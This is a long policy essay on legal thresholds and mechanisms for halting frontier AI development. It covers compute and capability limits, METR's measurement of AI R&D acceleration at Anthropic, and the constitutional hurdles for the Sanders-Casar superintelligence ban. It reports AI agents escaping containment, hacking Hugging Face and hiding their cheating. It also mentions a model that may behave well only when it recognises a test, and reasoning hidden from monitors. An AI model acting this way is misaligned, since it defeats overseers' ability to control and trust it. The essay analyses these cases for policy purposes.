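These laws determine who must report, test or plan, but none prohibits training at a given level of compute. A slightly wrong reporting threshold means some unnecessary paperwork for a company or a missed report for a regulator, while an equally wrong threshold for a halt stops a harmless project or lets a dangerous one continue. A figure that works well enough for reporting may therefore be too crude for a halt.

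One great advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A rule of thumb for pre-training is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it processes) and then by six. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

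Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model would be nine times over the European threshold but just under California's. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and California's rules would apply too, though nobody would expect the extra text to make a safe model dangerous. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training software rewards good answers. California's SB 53 counts that stage, so a developer would have to add its compute to the total.

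### How better methods weaken a compute line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combined the results of many tests into one scale to compare models released years apart. It estimated that the efficiency of training methods improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about a sixth as many operations a year later.

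| Years after training the first model | Operations needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Biden issued his order a little more than three years ago, in October 2023. If the sixfold rate has held since then, a company could now match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations at that time using less than a two-hundredth of the compute. To keep its threshold at a constant level of ability, a legislature would have to divide the figure by six every year, and each cut would extend coverage to smaller companies and eventually universities.

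The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at roughly 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations. But about half of notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. For many frontier models, outsiders therefore do not know whether training compute exceeds a regulatory threshold.

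Anthropic resolved some of that uncertainty on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a user relayed McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

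Even with that caution, the disclosure greatly weakens the case for a halt defined by 10^26 operations, because such a halt would have let Anthropic keep training most of its 2026 models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the paper, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above that threshold. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on all the computing a company devotes to research would therefore be more robust than a limit on individual runs, but it would need much more auditing.

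IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes the company's training is more efficient. Anthropic's figures are easier to believe because it is arguing for a rule that would bind it more tightly. But at a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

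*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identified a related problem early on. Companies were shifting from larger pre-training runs to models that reason for longer when they answer a question. A threshold based on training compute excludes this extra computation because it happens after training. Regulators can best use such a threshold as a first filter, to decide which companies to examine more closely.

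### A limit on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training (lower is better). He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In effect, this would be a series of short moratoria, each with an exit condition.

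Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and unlike an ordinary test, it stays informative once models get nearly everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an earlier warning than tests on the finished model. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

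| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Second, Kaplan argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse. Small changes near the end of pre-training would raise the loss without harming the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss. To get a worse capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. Manipulating loss would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

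Third, he argues that if the law limited only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. He thinks this is riskier because any mistake in how the software assigns rewards teaches the model to misbehave. He offers some evidence from four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In Anthropic's automated audit, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, with the other two in between.

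Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It is limited to four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for the audit. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan concedes that there is evidence for this too.

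The chief scientists of two leading companies, who have more data than almost anyone, disagree about whether more pre-training or more reinforcement learning is the greater risk. For a regulator, this is a more serious problem than the lack of a probability estimate, because it leaves no agreed way to rank kinds of training by danger. A regulator could halt both kinds without resolving the disagreement, but to halt only the more dangerous one it would have to decide which scientist is right.

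### Capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold comes closer to what people fear. Several developers' policies name abilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this, in which novices attempt a simulated series of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without. Testers then measure how much more often those with the model's help succeed.

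A regulator can learn far more from this than from a count of operations, but the test has to be run on a finished model, and in practice the company mostly does that itself. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, does some of this work from outside. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

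The tests are also becoming less able to distinguish between strong models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. Testers then need longer and harder tasks, which take more time to build and grade. A law could handle this by naming the ability in general terms and letting the regulator update the test, though companies would be less certain how the law applies to them.

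A risk threshold would answer the objection most directly because it would limit how likely and how large a harm may be. The FAA can use a numerical threshold because it has decades of accident records. AI companies lack such records and mostly describe risk in words. Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and Anthropic called the danger of catastrophe from automated research "very low" in its February risk report.

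METR (2026) reviewed that February report and agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to be very informative about the level of risk. The company had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR reached the same conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field since its release. An outside reviewer could therefore find bad reasoning in a risk assessment without being able to quantify the risk. That is useful to a regulator, who would still need much more to set an enforceable threshold.

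### What METR could measure inside Anthropic

Amodei's proposed law includes a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version would be a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research, like the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Evaluators with access could check this fairly simply by comparing the date training ended with the date researchers began using the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) outlines how records of chip use might verify compliance. A harder version would limit how fast capabilities improve, or how much of the improvement AI itself causes.

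The best evidence on whether anyone could measure that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

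Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main public evidence was the company's capability index.

- In the main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
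- Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests varies, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.
- With models from all developers included, it fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees' impressions were little help. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. Even if that is true, a quick experiment may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

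These ranges are a serious problem for a speed limit. If a law had forbidden progress at more than 1.5 times the historical rate, METR's best estimate would have put Anthropic in breach, but several reasonable ways of analysing the same scores would not. The company would have contested the finding. The uncertainty remained even after eleven weeks of unusually good access, with a company that had agreed to cooperate.

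The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", the evaluators wrote. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

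METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private wording. In its public risk report for August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", Brinsa reports. In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic suspected this was too high, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the company's own estimate was to two.

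Anthropic had written its own threshold for automated AI research, and it also changed that threshold in the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

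The objection is right that regulators know less than the companies, but secrecy is part of the reason. Anthropic could show METR its data, and a law could require it to show the same data to a government agency, which would protect it as regulators protect other trade secrets. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside check would matter.

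Access would also let regulators learn about new models sooner. Anthropic did not reveal the scores of three unreleased models until December. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. A regulator who watched only public releases would have assessed a less capable model than Anthropic already had.

Access would still leave some uncertainty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Experts had also failed to predict the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The companies were still finding out the answer themselves, so they were not hiding it from him.

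### Whether the evidence justifies slowing now

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considered much the same uncertainty and advised the government to prepare to slow AI, but not to slow it yet. They thought faster automated research could produce new ways of attacking people, such as engineered viruses, before defences were ready. It could also advance faster than companies' ability to control their models, or give one company a dangerous lead over the others. They found these risks plausible but "difficult to evaluate based on existing evidence", and they regard slowing AI as a drastic step because AI's benefits could be very large.

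Their evidence on the trend was mixed. The length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23%. But Epoch AI's capability index showed no recent speed-up as of August. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR's later work strengthens the case for a recent speed-up, mainly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

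If a slowdown becomes necessary, Fist and Khan want it to apply only to the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm, with thresholds set in advance through rigorous analysis. Companies would move staff and computing power to safety research and to useful applications of existing models. They also see a threshold as a possible compromise, because people who doubt that AI can greatly accelerate its own development give up little by accepting a limit that applies only if that happens.

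That is a good argument for writing the rule early. It also fits Collingridge's advice, since measures such as reporting requirements and better monitoring are easy to reverse if the danger turns out to be small. But critics of a threshold say nobody can do the "rigorous analysis", and METR's wide range suggests that such analysis would not produce a precise figure. Officials would have to either choose a deliberately cautious figure and accept that it might stop a company too soon, or wait for a clear result and risk acting too late.

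Waiting is harder to defend when progress is accelerating. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. He adds that regulators still have to define AI-driven self-improvement, and without that definition a company could not tell which research the limit covered.

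## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the law a halt would have to survive

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban AI that improves itself. The halts on drilling, aircraft and embryo editing all worked through a lease or permit that companies already needed. AI developers need neither, so the bill relies on criminal law, which applies to everyone.

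### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system counts if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar wrote before the text was ready, set the first threshold lower, at matching human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already do that. Outperforming people in most domains is a harder test to meet, though someone would still have to decide how to count domains.

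A second ban covers systems with what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any one of the six, even inside a company.

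The bill's moratorium, which is separate from both bans, would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The European Union presumes systemic risk at that threshold, which is about a ninetieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a federal charter, Stan reports. It would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the system to the public. Congress would be creating the kind of licence that regulators suspended in the Boeing and Cruise cases.

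AI companies would have no way to end the pause. Congress would have to fund the department, the president nominate a secretary and the Senate confirm one, so any of them could prolong the pause by not acting. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after its founding law of 2002, but it did so mostly by absorbing existing agencies, whereas a Department of AI would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it had just stopped. A government can at least finish the department's task, unlike California's wait for a nuclear waste store. A deadline for the rules would make the pause much more credible as a temporary measure.

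People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". States normally charter American companies, but the federal government could revoke the new federal charter itself. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, and AI executives have publicly described the risks of their products for years.

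### The supporters' case and the models already in use

Sen. Bernie Sanders told reporters that if AI industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He mentioned a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

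His main example was the Hugging Face attack. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The attack is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of current models, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since engineers may learn to prevent such escapes.

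Some people inside the companies support the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and that people should not take the gamble. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Casar instead argued that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", which is plainly true of aircraft and medicines.

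Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

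Reason is right about the wording. The ban on precursor traits would remove the leading models from the market and stop work on their successors, even though Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Unlike the pause, the ban has no exit condition. Investors could also be liable, because the bill covers funding.

Supporters could reply that models with these abilities should not be on the market. The sponsors' summary suggests a gentler plan, in which the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". But a company has to keep a model while removing a capability from it, and under a ban on possession its staff would be committing a crime while they worked. So would an outside laboratory that held a copy to study the fault, unless the law exempted it. Congress could fix this with a grace period and an exemption for safety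 research.

Some critics of the bill are open to a halt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and would bind only the United States. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and certainly needs an AI agency. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

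### Casar's narrower bill and the new Congress

Casar seems to have noticed the problem. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop RSI until people had better control of the situation, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would be a moratorium, although he calls it a ban.

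When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Reason reports that that bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The skinny bill would therefore need a definition, which METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed is hard to write. A compulsory waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days would be the easiest version to draft, because it would not require defining "automate."

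Neither bill will pass this year. Fortune wrote that the first was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it expires with that Congress on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can then reintroduce it to a House and Senate under Democratic control. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

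Democrats also have competing plans, including Slotkin's. In June a bipartisan group released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set federal rules and override some state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A limit on automated research has a better chance than the Sanders-Casar bill, since Amodei has asked for something similar and it would leave existing products on sale. Congress might pass a broader halt after a serious accident, and its drafters would probably start from an existing text, so the flaws in the Sanders-Casar bill matter even if it never gets a vote.

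### What a president could order without Congress

A future president who wanted a halt might not wait for Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and so prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, so he relied on his position as president and commander in chief. The steel companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

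Judges now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which depends on what Congress has done.

- A president who acts with Congress's authorisation is at his strongest.
- If Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain.
- If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, he is at his weakest.

Congress has not said whether a president may halt AI training, so an order today would fall in the uncertain middle at best. Truman's position was weaker because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and rejected the idea. If Congress voted down a bill that let the president stop AI development, companies would cite the vote in court. A bill that died in committee would help them much less.

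The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress renews every few years, is the statute people suggest most often. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's power to collect information from industry to make companies report large training runs. In principle, a president could use the Act to fill the leading companies' data centres with government work, such as safety research, leaving little room for training.

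In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines so that their workers and equipment would move to copper and other metals the war needed. It used a wartime allocation power worded almost the same as the one in the Defense Production Act of 1950. But the board wanted the miners and machines for other work, while a president who wants a halt would mainly want the chips to go unused. The 1950 Act also allows control of the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, and only when the government cannot meet its defence needs otherwise. A court would probably see an order to leave chips idle as a misuse of a law about production.

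The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is no better suited to a halt. It lets a president who declares an emergency block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. A prohibition is closer to the Act's wording than a tax, because the text also mentions preventing and prohibiting transactions. The larger difficulty is that an American company training a model in Texas is neither foreign nor a threat from abroad. Government lawyers could argue that foreign investors' stakes in the company are a foreign interest in its property, but that argument would let a president shut down nearly any large company.

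Three of the six justices in the tariff majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an old or general law gives the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. The Court applied the same idea to a moratorium in August 2021, when it ended the federal halt on evictions during the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had relied on a 1944 law that let it take measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading, with examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The majority thought those examples showed that Congress had meant to grant only a modest power. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine against a federal climate plan for power stations, in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

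Using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to halt frontier AI would closely resemble the eviction case, because the government would be relying on general wording for a purpose Congress had never considered. The government would stress national security, where courts usually defer more, but the three justices in the tariff case refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. A president could still do much without Congress, through contracts, private pressure and the export rules used to take Fable 5 offline. These measures might secure several weeks of restraint while lawyers argued. An order to stop training across the industry for six months would very probably need a new statute.

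### Free speech

A statute would settle the president's authority, but companies could still challenge it under the Constitution. They would probably begin with free speech, because courts have treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the First Amendment protected his source code. The panel found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had no firm deadline and no court could review their decisions. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, but added that the government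 has more room to regulate what code does.

Bernstein and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish text that other programmers could read. A training run produces billions of numbers without publishing them. No one wrote these numbers, hardly anyone can interpret them, and people value them for what they make a computer do. A company's choices about a model's character and values give the result some expressive content, but a court could still reasonably treat a limit on training as a limit on an industrial process that affects speech only indirectly.

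Such a law would probably face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this test in January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland*. Congress had barred American app stores and hosting services from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech and upheld it without dissent, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. They deferred to Congress's prediction of what China might do, although the government had not shown that China had already done so.

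That deference would help a halt on AI, which would also rest on a forecast. But the justices emphasised how narrow their ruling was, and they relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the app. Congress could not say that a foreign adversary controls OpenAI or Google. It would also have to explain why a lesser measure, such as mandatory testing, would not be enough.

The government would have more trouble stopping people from publishing research. In 1979 it asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to block an article in the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. The case is the best American precedent for suppressing dangerous technical knowledge, but it is a weak one because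 the government dropped it six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on it. A halt that restricted computation but not publication would avoid this legal dispute, but researchers could keep publishing methods that make each training run more productive.

The approval system that would follow the pause is more open to legal challenge than the pause itself. The department would decide whether the public may use a system that mostly produces words, and one of the forbidden traits is the capacity to deceive. Companies would argue that this amounts to requiring a licence to speak. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In a 2025 ruling in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to say that they did, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive them. The drafters could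 protect the approval system by giving the department a short deadline and companies a quick appeal to a court, both of which the licensing system in Bernstein lacked.

### Compensation for a halt

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Some regulations count as takings because they destroy the property's value, even though the owner keeps it. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the leading case on temporary halts. Between 1981 and 1984, a planning agency imposed two moratoria, lasting 32 months in total, that stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to keep the water clear. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them money because they had lost every use of their land during that time.

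The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a judge must consider the property over its whole life, and that land no one can build on for 32 months regains its value when the halt ends. He also feared that an automatic right to payment would push officials into hasty decisions. Courts instead weigh how badly the rule hurts the owner, how far it upsets reasonable expectations, and what kind of action the government took. Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

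An AI company that had to stop training would have a weak claim under that test. It could still sell access to its existing models and use its chips to serve customers or rent them out. Its leaders have asked for regulation for years, so they could hardly say that a halt surprised them. The wartime closure of the gold mines is also a close precedent. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had never taken over or used the mines. The ban on precursor traits is more vulnerable to such a claim than the pause, because it would leave a company with a model it could neither use nor sell.

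The sponsors also want the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The government might not have to compensate the owner, since governments have long destroyed dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's order that landowners cut down red cedars carrying a disease fatal to apple crops, even though the state did not pay for the lost value of the trees. A court that accepted Congress's view of the danger could treat a model the same way.

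In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. A landowner could build something else in the meantime, which weakens any claim for compensation. But the Tahoe agency was working on a plan with a foreseeable end, while Congress might take a decade to pass a law or never pass one, so Stevens's warning about long halts would apply more strongly.

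A successful takings claim would not normally lift the halt, because the owner sues for money while the law stays in force. Takings law therefore affects the cost of a moratorium much more than whether Congress can impose one. If Congress worried about the cost, it could set aside a fund in advance.

### Vagueness

The bill's criminal penalties create a more serious problem, because a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the clause left judges unsure how to estimate the risk of a crime and how much risk was enough. Critics make a similar objection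 to any risk threshold for AI, but in a criminal case the objection would free a defendant.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is vaguer than the words in *Johnson*. Nearly any advance in AI could lead to it, including a faster chip or a better way to store data, and experts disagree about which ones will. The six listed traits are more definite, but some are very broad. A poker program bluffs, so it has a capacity to deceive humans. Much ordinary software modifies its own functions when it installs an update. Prosecutors would leave such programs alone, but a court may object to a law that depends on their judgment.

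The government would have two decent answers. First, *Johnson* involved the odd exercise of judges imagining a typical version of a crime, and Scalia accepted that juries can apply words like "substantial risk" to what a defendant really did. Here, a jury could hear evidence about one particular model. Second, courts are more forgiving when a law punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, and when it regulates businesses that can take legal advice or ask an agency what a rule means. The recklessness requirement partly meets the first condition. The second would require a Department of AI that was open and answering questions, so the ban would be most vulnerable if it took effect before then.

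The pause avoids this problem because its threshold is a number, 10^25 operations of training compute. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier Senate bill, also defined advanced AI by training compute, at 10^26 operations, and let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule. Compute is a poor measure of danger, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed, but a defendant can know whether a model exceeds the threshold. The precursor traits are much closer to what people fear but give far less warning of what is illegal. A sensible drafter would define the crime by the compute threshold and let the department apply the traits, so that a company would get an order about a particular model before anyone could go to prison over it. If Congress kept the present wording and a court struck down the traits, the pause would probably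 survive, since judges usually remove only the faulty part of a law.

### Asking a court to stop the companies

Some campaigners have gone to court without waiting for a new law. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They are asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger.

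California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a judge order a company to stop. Judges often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show that a company broke an AI statute or that a disaster has already happened. The executives' warnings help them, because a company would struggle to dismiss a danger as fantasy when its own chief executive has described it in detail.

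The suit is still hard to win. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes qualify by diverting its resources to fight the practice, which may be enough for Public Citizen. The companies can also argue that California's legislature addressed frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require safety plans and incident reports rather than a halt. California judges may decline to apply this law when a case would require them to settle a complex question of economic policy, and whether to stop five of the largest AI developers is clearly such a question.

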